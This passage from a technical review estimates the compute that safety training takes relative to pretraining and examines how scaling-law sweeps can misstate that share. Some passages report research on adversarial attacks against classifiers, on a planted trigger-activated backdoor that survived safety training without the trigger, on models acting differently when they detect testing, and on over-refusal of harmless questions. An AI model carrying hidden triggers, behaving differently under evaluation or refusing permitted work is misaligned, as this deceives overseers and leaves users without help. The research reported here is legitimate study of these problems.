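*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* also tests on a small scale how fine-tuning changes the best split. The researchers fine-tuned their models on three sets of science questions and fitted the law again. The best ratio was still far above 20 but somewhat lower than for the base models, as the work of Springer and colleagues would suggest. The size of the best individual model changed less consistently. With supervised fine-tuning, it rose from 37 to 84 million parameters on one set, fell from 149 to 37 million on another and stayed the same on the third, though the base models had solved almost none of the questions in any set. The researchers also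 used the same learning rate for every model, which may have exaggerated the damage to those pretrained longest. The fine-tuning taught the models to answer questions rather than refuse them, so the result is at most a hint that safety training would slightly lower the best ratio.

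## Estimating the compute an alignment phase needs

The effect of a safety phase's compute alone on the best ratio of tokens to parameters depends on s, the phase's compute divided by pretraining compute. Developers rarely publish s. Their disclosures cover post-training as a whole, so they give direct evidence about that total but only an upper limit on the safety portion. The evidence on how the compute needed for safety training grows with model size is indirect, because it comes from text classifiers and small corrections to language models.

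### Counting tokens

A developer can estimate s by counting tokens. Training on a token takes about 6N operations, and generating a token, or reading one without learning from it, takes about 2N. The compute of the phase is therefore about

m × (6N·T + 2N·G + 2N_g·J),

where

- T is the number of tokens the model trains on, counted again for each pass over the data
- G is the number it generates, plus any that a frozen copy of the model reads to calculate the KL penalty
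- J is the number that a reward model or other grader with N_g parameters reads or writes
- m is the number of times the developer runs the phase, including tuning and failed runs.

Dividing by 6ND gives

s = m × (T + G/3 + (N_g/N)·J/3)/D.

If the grader is as large as the model, N cancels out and only the token counts matter. A supervised fine-tuning token counts the same as a pretraining token. A reinforcement learning token counts as two, because the model generates it and trains on it, and a frozen copy of the model and a grader each read it. Generating the token and each of the two readings take a third as much compute as training on it. For a mixture-of-experts model, N is the number of active parameters.

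*Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), for example, describes SU-01, a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Its developers fine-tuned it for four passes over 338,000 worked solutions of less than 8,000 tokens each, which is at most 10.8 billion tokens. They then ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning, each with 128 prompts and 8 replies per prompt. That makes 204,800 replies of at most 160,000 tokens each, or at most 32.8 billion tokens. If each reinforcement learning token counts as two pretraining tokens, the two stages are equivalent to at most 76 billion pretraining tokens. For a base model pretrained on 30 trillion tokens, s would be at most 0.25%, and lower in practice because most replies would not reach the limit.

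Training recipes vary widely among models of the same size. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and SU-01 both have 30 billion parameters with 3 billion active, but Nemotron-Cascade 2 used roughly 26.6 million fine-tuning examples, nearly 80 times as many as SU-01, and then went through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

The number of replies per prompt can also vary widely. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines how best to divide a fixed total number of replies between prompts per step, replies per prompt and steps. The best number of replies per prompt rose with the budget and then levelled off, at around 512 for mathematics problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60% of the time. A developer who moved from 8 replies per prompt to 512 without cutting anything else would multiply the reinforcement-learning compute by 64. It is unknown whether safety prompts behave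 the same way.

Counting operations also understates the chip time that generation takes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two models from Xiaomi, breaks down the cost of reinforcement learning for the larger one, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Generating replies took 43.8% of the cost, training 43.5% and grading 12.7%. Based on operation counts, generation should have cost only a third as much as training. Part of the difference comes from replies that the developers discarded because all attempts at a problem had succeeded or all had failed. The model also has to reprocess any unfinished reply after each update. Grading cost 29% as much as training, close to the third that the formula assumes for a grader of equal size.

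### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI reported that training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT took about 65 petaflop/s-days, or 1.8% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations performed in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

DeepSeek's V3 used even less compute for post-training. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gives the reported total for training as 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million. DeepSeek attributed only about 5,000 of those hours, or 0.2%, to post-training. However, the total excludes the compute used to train a separate reasoning model, and V3 learned partly from examples generated by that model.

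A year later, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost for V3.2. Its developers trained several specialist models, used those to teach a single model, and ran thousands of steps of reinforcement learning. A figure of that size is plausible given an independent test in *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), where one step of reinforcement learning on V3.2 took 427 chip-hours. A thousand such steps would take 15% of the chip-hours used for all of V3's training, although the chips and settings were different.

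The reported share also depends on where a developer draws the line between pretraining and post-training. V3.2 began with 946 billion tokens of continued pretraining, about 6% of the size of V3's original training text. Counting such a stage as post-training would raise the reported share by about six percentage points.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports elapsed time for an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining took about 47 days and post-training about 9, on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The ratio of post-training to pretraining time is 19%, or 21% after adjusting for 9.5 days when pretraining used only half the cluster. This is an upper limit on the compute ratio, since post-training may have left some chips idle. The nine days include repeated runs at different learning rates, so the ratio already includes m. The nine days exclude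 the longer reinforcement-learning run that produced the later Olmo 3.1.

Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.9 million for the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash. Olmo 3's figures allow a rough comparison with pretraining. Its main run performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, and Ettinger and colleagues price a chip at $2 an hour. At those rates, pretraining would cost about $14 million for Pro (42 billion active parameters, 30 trillion tokens) and about $8 million for Flash (15 billion active parameters, 48 trillion tokens). Xiaomi's actual speed and prices may have been quite different.

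| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | 1.8% | Operations |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 0.2% | Chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 2025 | More than 10% | Developer's statement |
| Olmo 3 32B, 2025 | At most about 20% | Days on one cluster |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash, 2026 | About 11% | Dollars, reinforcement learning only, pretraining estimated |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 2026 | About 19% | Dollars, reinforcement learning only, pretraining estimated |

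Differences of a few percentage points in this table mean little because the percentages have different bases, but the rise from about 1% to 10% or more is too large to be an artefact of the units. Much of the rise probably comes from longer replies. For example, each step of MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning used about 25,000 attempts averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens each.

### The safety portion

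Safety training may account for little of this growth. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning covered coding, general office work, visual tasks and cybersecurity, and Xiaomi measured the benefit in benchmark scores. MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 as training compute accumulated.

Open data mixtures give a better idea of how much alignment compute goes to safety. In Tulu 3, a post-training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, about 111,000 of the 939,000 fine-tuning examples, or 12%, concern safety or requests that a model should decline. The share of compute could be much smaller, because refusals tend to be short. If safety examples averaged 300 tokens and the others 1,000, safety examples would make up about 4% of the tokens. Tulu 3's final stage of reinforcement learning covered mathematics and precise instruction following, which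 makes safety's share of the whole recipe even smaller.

Dividing up the data shows how much of the phase dealt with safety, but not how much compute a developer would save by leaving safety out. A model has to follow instructions before it can learn which ones to decline, so safety training relies on compute that the developer would have spent anyway. A late safety failure can also add compute by forcing the developer to repeat a stage that consists mostly of mathematics and code. The most direct way to measure the compute that safety adds is to compare the total compute of two complete projects, one with a safety target and one without.

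A dedicated safety phase can take very little compute. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 examples for safety training. At 500 tokens per reply, one pass of supervised fine-tuning and one of preference training on pairs would take about as much compute as pretraining on 18 million tokens. Qwen2.5, one of the model families they used, was pretrained on 18 trillion tokens, so s would be about one part in a million. However, both models already had some safety training, and recovering the instruction-following ability they lost could take far more compute than the safety phase.

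### How the need grows with model size

A larger model takes more operations per token but may need fewer examples. Whether s rises or falls depends on which effect is larger and on how fast pretraining compute grows.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, studied adversarial training in classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The classifiers first learned tasks such as recognising spam. They then trained in rounds on a mix of ordinary inputs and inputs altered by an automatic attack, with new attacks run each round. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% at every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute to become equally robust.

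Training spam classifiers on altered inputs, using only 0.001% of their pretraining compute, cut an attack's success rate from about 50% to less than 10%. Without this training, one spam classifier was easier to fool than another, even though it had more than 50 times as many parameters.

A weakness of any single figure for s is that its fixed target assumes a fixed attacker. Howe and colleagues found that, at every model size, when they doubled the training compute, the attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the attack compute. If the attack compute needed rose only as the square root of the training compute, for example, withstanding an attacker with ten times the compute would require a safety phase a hundred times larger. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so it could eventually reverse.

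The robustness also carried over only partly to other attacks. It protected models of every size against a weaker attack, and larger models resisted a slightly modified version of the original attack better than smaller ones did. No model reliably resisted a version that differed more. The compute needed to withstand one attack is therefore a lower limit on the compute needed to withstand several.

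A single-author preprint by Canale reanalysed these experiments to estimate how the compute needed for the safety phase grows with model size. Across eight model sizes up to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed to reduce the success rate of attacks on the spam classifier to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (the 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78). All the models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute grew in proportion to N. The safety phase therefore fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49.

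The training recipe makes this result less certain. To keep compute similar across sizes, Howe and colleagues ran up to 60 rounds on the smallest model and only 5 on the largest, and they strengthened the attacks more gradually for the small models. These choices may have inflated the small models' compute and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models had the same number of rounds, but they give an exponent of 0.25 with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the exponent is too low. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack, no model met the target against the stronger one, so the compute needed under that recipe has no measurable exponent.

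The fixed 300 billion tokens also complicate the trend. They amount to about 39,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 115 for the largest, so the small models were trained much further past the compute-optimal point. At a constant 20 tokens per parameter, pretraining compute would grow as N². If the compute needed for alignment still grew as N^0.60, s would fall about 25-fold for each tenfold increase in model size, instead of 2.5-fold.

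### Correcting language models of different sizes

Canale also ran a pilot closer to ordinary safety training, using Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Canale trained a small set of added parameters on each model, left the original parameters unchanged, and counted the examples needed to reach a target for one behaviour at a time. Multiplying the number of tokens by 6N gives the compute. An exponent of 1 means models of every size need the same number of examples, and a lower exponent means larger models need fewer.

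| Behaviour to correct | Exponent, all sizes | 95% interval | Exponent, 7 billion parameters and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Stated preferences for power, survival and similar aims | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.62 to 1.05 | 0.93 |

The sycophancy figures include two extra runs on the largest model, which Canale added after the one planned run at that size gave an odd result. Without the extra runs, the exponent over all sizes was 0.89. Canale classes the exponent as undetermined in both cases because the data are consistent with growth in proportion to model size.

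The exponents rise with size in every row, so the figures for the whole range mostly reflect how hard the smallest models were to correct. Curved fits put the exponent at 72 billion parameters at about 1.15 for false answers and 0.99 for stated preferences. The intervals are wide, especially for false answers, but the number of examples needed may stop falling with size once models are large.

The figure for false answers is also flattering to large models. Before any correction, the smallest model chose the false answer 53% of the time and the largest only 12%, and the target was 10%. The largest model therefore had hardly anything left to correct. When the target was instead half of each model's own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The starting value differs from the table because this check used a simpler rule for when a model had met the target.)

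A repeat on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters gave exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for stated preferences. The exponent for stated preferences rises to 0.85 without the smallest model, which lost too much capability during training to count as a success.

The results were very different for hidden behaviour. Canale planted a fixed, hostile reply that a model produced whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then tried to remove it with safety training. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size tested, but without the trigger it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The setup may have made removal harder than usual, because training could counteract the parameters that held the behaviour but not change them. Even so, an estimate of the compute needed to correct a failure is of little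 use to a developer who doesn't know what to correct.

Canale proves that if the total compute is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a fit to small models underestimates the growth at large sizes. This can happen when different risks have different exponents. For example, suppose that 90% of the compute in a safety phase for a 1-billion-parameter model grows as N^0.5 and the other 10% grows as N. For a model a thousand times larger, the part that grows as N would take 78% of the phase's compute.

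The benefit of model size also flattens in reinforcement learning on mathematics. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of the same seven sizes and found that larger models generally learned more from each unit of compute, but that this advantage grew slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute. Llama 3 models showed the same pattern. If safety training behaves like mathematics training, the compute a phase needs would grow much more slowly than model size at first and then nearer to in proportion to it, consistent with Canale's pilot.

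Tan and colleagues also found that they could reuse the same problems up to 25 times without a significant loss in performance, although reusing them 100 times caused overfitting. Readers therefore can't reliably estimate T from the size of a safety dataset unless the developer also reports the number of passes.

### Labels, tests and failed runs

Compute can be a small part of the cost of safety training. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, put the compute for one training example at $0.00002 to $0.0003 for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a human label at $0.50 to $1. At those prices, 100,000 labelled preference pairs would cost $50,000 to $100,000 to collect and up to about $30 to train on. Labels written by another model cost about $0.001 each, which is still more than the compute. Compute is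 a larger share of the cost for long agentic tasks, where a program can check the outcome and a single attempt can run to more than 100,000 tokens.

Their main result makes s harder to estimate. They varied the split of examples between supervised fine-tuning and a later preference or reinforcement-learning stage. For most tasks, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters came within 10% of the best score on 55 to 75% of the possible splits. Two developers could therefore reach similar results with quite different amounts of compute, because a reinforcement-learning token takes about twice as much compute as a supervised one, and reinforcement learning needs many replies per prompt.

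Testing also takes a lot of compute. In Canale's pilot, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the chip time for models of 3 billion parameters and above. Canale left both evaluation and the work of finding the failures out of the exponents. Including evaluation would raise the chip time to between 1.8 and 3.4 times that of training alone.

Developers can reduce the compute used by failed runs by looking for faults in a smaller copy of the model. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* describes copies that keep only some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. For DeepSeek-V3.2, using such a copy cut the compute for one step from 427 chip-hours to 12.8, about 33-fold.

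Safety can also take calendar time that s does not measure. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The plausible values of s vary widely, so the estimates below use three scenarios. Each assumes a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens and includes only training aimed at safety.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
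|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised and preference training | 0.4 billion tokens and 0.2 billion tokens | Negligible | Negligible |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | None | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Replies per prompt, and tokens per reply | None | 16 replies of 2,000 tokens | 16 replies of 30,000 tokens |
| Passes over the prompts | None | 5 | 5 |
| Grader, as large as the model | None | Reads each reply once | Uses three times as much compute |
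| Complete runs, m | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Resulting s | 0.01% | 1% | 21% |

In the low scenario, a chat model learns to refuse from fixed examples, much as in the open recipes. In the middle scenario, the model learns from its own replies to harmful and borderline requests. A developer who spent 10% of pretraining compute on post-training, and a tenth of that on safety, would also spend 1% of pretraining compute on safety.

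In the high scenario, safety training involves long tasks in which the model uses tools and could do damage. One run would train on 240 billion tokens, about as many as in 75 steps of MiMo-V2.6's reinforcement learning, so a run of this size is feasible. But all five runs together would take as large a share of compute as all of Olmo 3's post-training, so the published disclosures fit the low and middle scenarios better. Longer replies account for most of the gap between the middle and high estimates, so a developer who knows only the number of safety prompts could misestimate the compute by a factor of ten or more.

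If every model size used the same number of safety-phase tokens, the best ratio would stay below 21 tokens per parameter in the low and middle scenarios and rise to about 34 in the high one. If a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text and needed the same number of safety examples, the share s would fall to a tenth of its value. It would stay the same only if the safety phase used ten times as many tokens, which could happen if the larger model took on longer tasks or faced stronger attacks.

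### Should safety take more compute as models grow?

*The Sweet Lesson*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that safety methods should improve as they receive more compute. The title refers to computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that methods able to exploit growing compute tend to beat those built on human insight. The post's examples include debates between AI systems that become more informative as they go on, and guardrails that estimate an action's risk more accurately the longer they run. If such methods work, a developer with more compute would have good reason to raise s instead of letting it fall.

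One reader of the post points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with compute, but only until reward over-optimisation sets in. Larger reward models reduce this problem, so compute for the reward model would have to grow along with compute for training.

The opposing argument is that developers can confine compute-intensive safety measures to the few tasks that could cause a catastrophe. If 0.1% of tasks received 100 times the usual compute, the total would rise by only about 10%. A company might reserve its most heavily checked systems for work such as training other AI models, much as a bank lets only a few employees move large sums. This would weaken the objection that a developer who spends extra compute on safety will lose out to competitors who don't.

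The saving depends on identifying the risky tasks in advance. If a cautious filter flagged 1% of tasks for the same treatment, total compute would roughly double, and any risky task it missed would get no extra protection. Training can't be limited to the risky tasks unless the developer trains a separate model for them, because a model uses the same weights for every task.

The two views conflict less over training than they appear to, because most of the compute they discuss goes into running models. That compute adds to the compute used to serve users, and it counts toward s only when developers train on the results, for example by rewarding a model for winning long debates or by having a compute-intensive, heavily checked system grade its replies. The high scenario would then be easier to reach, because G and J would both grow even if the number of safety prompts stayed the same.

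## Errors that imitate or hide a shift

Errors in a sweep can make safety training appear to shift the best ratio of tokens to parameters when it doesn't, or hide a shift when it does. Only errors that affect large and small models differently can do this, but they can be small. Suppose an error adds 0.01 to the loss for every tenfold increase in model size. Under the Chinchilla constants, the apparent best ratio would rise from 20 tokens per parameter to about 22 in a sweep at 10²⁰ FLOPs. At Chinchilla's budget, where the isoFLOP curve is flatter, it would rise to about 31. The evidence on these errors is indirect and comes from studies of base models, Canale's work on correcting single behaviours, and calculation.

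### Errors in the set-up

Researchers sometimes give small models a different safety recipe from large ones. Howe and colleagues, for example, gave their smallest classifiers the most rounds of adversarial training. Suppose the longer recipe doubled the compute that the smallest model needed, and this excess shrank steadily as models grew. Over the 340-fold range of sizes that Canale reanalysed, the estimated exponent relating safety compute to model size would be about 0.12 too low. Refitting with only the sizes that shared a recipe can reveal the error if enough sizes remain.

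It is safer to choose the recipe by the same procedure at every size, with the same list of settings, number of trial runs and rule for picking the best one. Using the same recipe at every size is only a partial remedy, because settings that suit one size may harm another.

The learning rate needs this treatment most. Large models usually need smaller updates than small ones. Reusing a rate tuned on the smallest model reduces the largest models' capability most, which makes the best split seem to favour small models. If the rate is tuned on the middle size instead, models at both ends suffer, and the curve becomes steeper around its old lowest point, which can hide a real shift. When the best rate for a model is the highest or lowest one tested, a better rate may lie outside the range. Differences in optimizer tuning explained part of the gap between the Kaplan and Hoffmann exponents, and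 they could easily account for a claimed change of a few hundredths in the exponent.

Another shortcut is to save several checkpoints from one pretraining run and treat each as a separate model. All but the last come from partway through the learning-rate schedule, so their loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. At a fixed budget, the largest models have trained on the least text, so they are furthest from the end of the schedule and their loss is raised the most. This effect shrinks at larger budgets, which makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

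Unfinished learning-rate schedules can also distort the tax. If lowering the learning rate late in pretraining makes a model easier to damage, as *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* reports, the final checkpoint will lose more capability in safety training than earlier ones. The tax would then seem to grow with the amount of pretraining text. A sudden jump at the last checkpoint would suggest that the schedule is responsible, while a steady rise would suggest that the amount of text is. Running a complete schedule for each training length avoids this problem. A less compute-intensive option is to keep the learning rate constant for most of one run and branch off a short decay phase at each length being compared.

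Published model families raise a different difficulty because developers sometimes train the small members by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger model's output probabilities. The small model then performs better than its own N and D would predict, because some of its ability came from compute used on the larger one. Schaeffer and colleagues tested a similar distortion by raising every parameter count in the Chinchilla data to a power s. This stretched or compressed the range of sizes, and the fitted α changed in proportion to 1/s.

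That result suggests how much distillation could matter. Suppose a family covers a hundredfold range of sizes, and distillation makes the smallest model perform like one twice as large, with the benefit fading steadily towards the largest. The fitted α would fall from 0.35 to 0.30, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters would appear to drop by 22% rather than 6% with each tenfold increase in compute. One sign of distillation is that small models beat the predictions of a law fitted to ordinary models, and the developer's report may also mention a teacher model. The simplest remedy is to use models trained on text alone, such as Pythia, a family of 16 open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters that were trained on the same text in the same order.

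Counting parameters inconsistently has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues note that including the embedding layers raised α from 0.135 to 0.366 in Pearce and Song's analysis. A researcher who counted a fixed-size safety classifier as part of the safety-trained models but not the base models would add the same number to every safety-trained model's N and create a false difference between the two laws.

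### Errors in the evaluation

A safety-trained model may decline a harmless exam question that it could have answered. If it declined 3% of the questions and would have got 70% of those right, its score would fall by 2.1 points with no loss of knowledge. A researcher who converted that drop into compute would overstate how much compute safety training adds. If small models declined more often than large ones, the added compute would also seem to shrink with model size, which would bias the comparison towards larger models.

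The apparent loss should mostly disappear when the researcher measures the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of grading its reply. Graders should also record refusals separately from wrong answers, so that the researcher can compare the two versions on the questions both attempted and report over-refusal as a separate drawback.

Safety scores have the opposite problem, because they can improve when a model only becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024), a meta-analysis covering dozens of models, found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and training compute. The most capable model on an isoFLOP curve would then need the least safety training to reach the target. Models at the two ends would need more and might lose more capability as a result. That would make the curve steeper around the base models' best split and could hide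 a shift. Canale recommends reporting each trend both as measured and after removing the part that a capability score predicts. MASK, for example, avoids much of the problem by measuring honesty separately from accuracy.

A fixed safety target can also require different amounts of change from different models. In Canale's pilot, large models started closer than small ones to the target for false answers. They started further from the sycophancy target, because the untrained models' agreement with the user's stated view rose with size from 61% to 96%. Repeating the analysis with a relative target, as Canale did for false answers, shows how much of a trend comes from the models' different starting points.

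The attacker or judge used in the test may miss a larger share of a large model's failures than of a small one's. Suppose an attack procedure finds 20 failures in each of two models. If it detects 80% of planted failures in the small model and 50% in the large one, the true totals are probably nearer 25 and 40. Planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones, so these corrected totals could still be too low. Canale also suggests running the test twice, once with a fixed attacker and once with an attacker that grows with the model, and attributing the difference between the two exponents to the attacker.

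Some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, and larger models tend to detect this more reliably. Researchers should therefore vary how realistic the prompts look and report any difference in behaviour.

Contamination means that test questions have appeared in the training text. At fixed compute, the smallest models train on the most text, so they are the most likely to have seen the answers. This raises their scores and makes the best ratio of text to model size appear higher than it is. Comparing each model with itself before and after safety training removes part of this error. However, if safety training disturbed memorised answers more than real understanding, it would appear to reduce ability more as pretraining increased. A score that drops when the questions are reworded is a sign of contamination. Researchers can also search the pretraining text for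 passages from the test, or write new questions. Canale checked for neither contamination nor test recognition in either of his studies.

Random variation in a model's replies adds noise to its score, and the amount may depend on model size. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, drew at least 30 samples per question to separate consistent errors from random ones. Among Qwen3 models, the share of errors that were random fell with size on easy questions but stayed constant or rose on the hardest. If both versions of a model have a 50% chance of answering correctly on the same 300 of 1,000 questions, a single attempt at each question gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 1.2 points, and thirty attempts reduce it to 0.2.

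More attempts don't help if the test has too few independent questions. The 2,000 items in Canale's sycophancy test came from only 55 questions, each put to the model by several invented users. When he resampled the questions and repeated the analysis, the exponent had a standard deviation of 0.18.

### The Chinchilla dispute

A fitting error can remain in a widely used result for years. Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula for loss as a function of N and D to estimate how fast the best model size grows with compute, and gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues found this interval implausibly narrow. Their own 80% interval was about 50 times as wide. Interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so getting an interval as narrow as the original would take about 600,000 training runs. The original study probably had fewer than 500.

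One of the original study's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers it compared with its stopping rule too small. The same fault affected the fits to resampled data that were used to estimate uncertainty. Each fit stopped close to where it had started, so the results were similar and the interval was very narrow.

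Rounding added a further error. The unpublished value of β was 0.2849, but the paper printed 0.28. At Chinchilla's budget, the formula gives a best ratio of about 59 tokens per parameter with the unrounded constants and about 93 with the rounded ones. Besiroglu and colleagues quote 70, which is between the two. Two research groups could therefore report very different ratios from identical data if only one of them rounded its exponents.

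The refit used losses that Besiroglu and colleagues read off the published figure, which were accurate only to about 0.01, and it left out five runs trained on extremely little text. But its agreement with the isoFLOP sweeps is good evidence that it is close to right. Anyone comparing a base-model law with a safety-trained one should likewise estimate the best split in at least two ways, restart the fit from many points with a strict stopping rule, and publish the constants unrounded.

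### Good fits that disagree

Even if the fitting program runs to completion, the answer may remain uncertain. In one of the four published sets of training runs that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed at 300 times the largest training budget that differed by a factor of 146. Part of the spread came from poor optimisation, but in a simulated example, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

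Their remedy is to report the whole range. Their algorithm divides the possible values of the constants into boxes, calculates the smallest error that any fit in each box could have, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a good fit. For a safety sweep, it would give one range of predictions for the base models and another for the safety-trained models. If the ranges overlap at some large budget, the two fits do not establish a difference there.

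The formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on several datasets. When both were fitted to an L-shaped subset of one dataset, in which N varies at one value of D and D varies at one value of N, the alternative had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error in the most distant predictions. When both were fitted to the full dataset, their errors were nearly equal. L-shaped data contains little information about how N and D interact, so extrapolations from it depend heavily on the choice of formula.

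Fitting a parabola to each isoFLOP curve avoids some of these difficulties, but the true curve is not quite a parabola, so the fitted parabola's lowest point can be in the wrong place even without noise. Czech and colleagues generated losses from known constants and tried to recover the best number of training tokens. With the original Chinchilla exponents, the estimate was 0.3% too low when the sweep covered half to twice the best value, and 5.1% too low when it covered a sixteenth to 16 times the best value. When one exponent was three times the other, the error in the widest sweep reached 23%.

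An off-centre sweep also makes the estimated ratio wrong. The ratio's trend with compute is still right if the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, but not if the centre drifts as budgets grow. In the simulations with a fixed offset, the estimate was pulled towards the centre of the sweep, so a researcher who centres both sweeps on the base models' best split may underestimate how far safety training has moved it. With exponents as similar as Chinchilla's, this effect is only a few per cent, but real sweeps have larger faults. When the parabola method was brought into line with a fit of the whole formula on Meta's Llama 3 data, nearly all the improvement came from removing off-centre and weakly curved results.

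A researcher can check for such errors by fitting the whole formula to all the runs. Czech and colleagues recommend searching only over α and β, and using ordinary least squares to solve directly for the best E, A and B for each pair. This makes the fit much more stable. If the estimated optimum for the safety-trained models is far from the centre of their sweep, adding runs on the far side of that optimum is better than using a more sophisticated fitting method.

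### Noise near the lowest point

The curve is so flat that nearly doubling the tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget can change the loss by only 0.001. The model with the lowest measured loss may therefore change between repeats of the same experiment.

Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty when dividing examples between supervised fine-tuning and a later stage. The best split on a small model was not reliably the best on a larger one, but the range of splits close to the best carried over much better. Part of that improvement is automatic, since wider ranges are more likely to overlap, but reporting a range is still more honest than reporting one number. For a safety sweep, repeated runs show how wide the range should be, and a shift smaller than that width needs evidence from fitted curves and many pairs of models.

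### Too few sizes

Canale worked out a formula for how precisely an experiment can estimate an exponent, given the number of model sizes, the range they cover, and σ, the typical scatter of the measurements around the fitted line on a natural-log scale. A σ of 0.1 means that a typical measurement is about 10% above or below the line. The row for three sizes below comes from applying his formula to a case he does not list.

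| Model sizes | Largest relative to smallest | 95% interval, either side | σ needed for an interval of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 times | 3.9σ | 0.03 |
| 5 | 100 times | 0.87σ | 0.11 |
| 7 | 100 times | 0.63σ | 0.16 |
| 8 | 160 times | 0.52σ | 0.19 |

With three sizes, as in the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, even 10% scatter leaves an interval of about ±0.4, which is too wide to distinguish a tax that falls with the square root of model size from one that hardly falls. In Canale's reanalysis of spam classifiers, σ was 0.59, about three times the value that would give an interval of ±0.1 with eight sizes. Repeating runs at the same sizes reduces only the scatter between runs. If one size has an unusual architecture or poor settings, every repeat will have the same fault, and only adding more sizes can reduce its effect.

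Models that never reach the safety target further reduce the number of usable sizes. In the pilot, the smallest Qwen2.5 model met the target in only one of its six runs on false answers and stated preferences. Leaving out failed runs makes small models seem easier to correct than they are. A fit that includes fewer model sizes than the experiment is a sign that failed runs were left out. A censored regression can include them, because each gives a lower limit on the training needed to reach the target. It can also handle runs that met the target between two checkpoints. If nearly every run fails, the data do not determine the exponent, even with this method.

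### Why small models can understate the trend

Canale's proof that fits to small models underestimate the growth at large sizes applies when the burden is a sum of parts with different exponents. With two parts, the total is

B(N) = a₁N^p + a₂N^q,

with a₁ and a₂ positive and q larger than p. On a log-log graph, the slope at any size is an average of p and q, weighted by each part's share of the total. As models grow, the faster-growing part takes a larger share and pulls the average towards q. The rate at which the slope rises with ln N equals the variance of the exponents under those weights, which can't be negative. The curve therefore bends upwards, and a straight line fitted to small models falls below it at every larger size.

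Suppose 95% of the burden for a 100-million-parameter model grows as N^0.3 and the other 5% grows in proportion to N.

| Parameters | Part growing as N^0.3 | Part growing as N | Total | Slope at this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0.34 |
| 1 billion | 190 | 50 | 240 | 0.45 |
| 10 billion | 378 | 500 | 878 | 0.70 |
| 1 trillion | 1,506 | 50,000 | 51,506 | 0.98 |

A line fitted to the first three sizes has a slope of 0.47 and predicts a burden of about 7,200 for the trillion-parameter model, a seventh of the true figure. The line would still look like a good fit, because it is within about 15% of all three points.

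The problem is visible in the slopes between neighbouring sizes, which here rise from 0.38 to 0.56. Canale advises reporting the slope at the top of the range alongside the overall fit. Undetected failures can increase the error. In a toy model with invented constants, his fitted exponent was 0.39 below the eventual one, and 0.15 of that gap came from a kind of failure that the tests never found.

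The proof assumes that every part is positive and has a fixed exponent, so it doesn't apply to an alignment tax that turns into a gain at large sizes, or to a failure that disappears as models improve. In those cases, a fit to small models could just as well be too pessimistic.

### A result built into its own data

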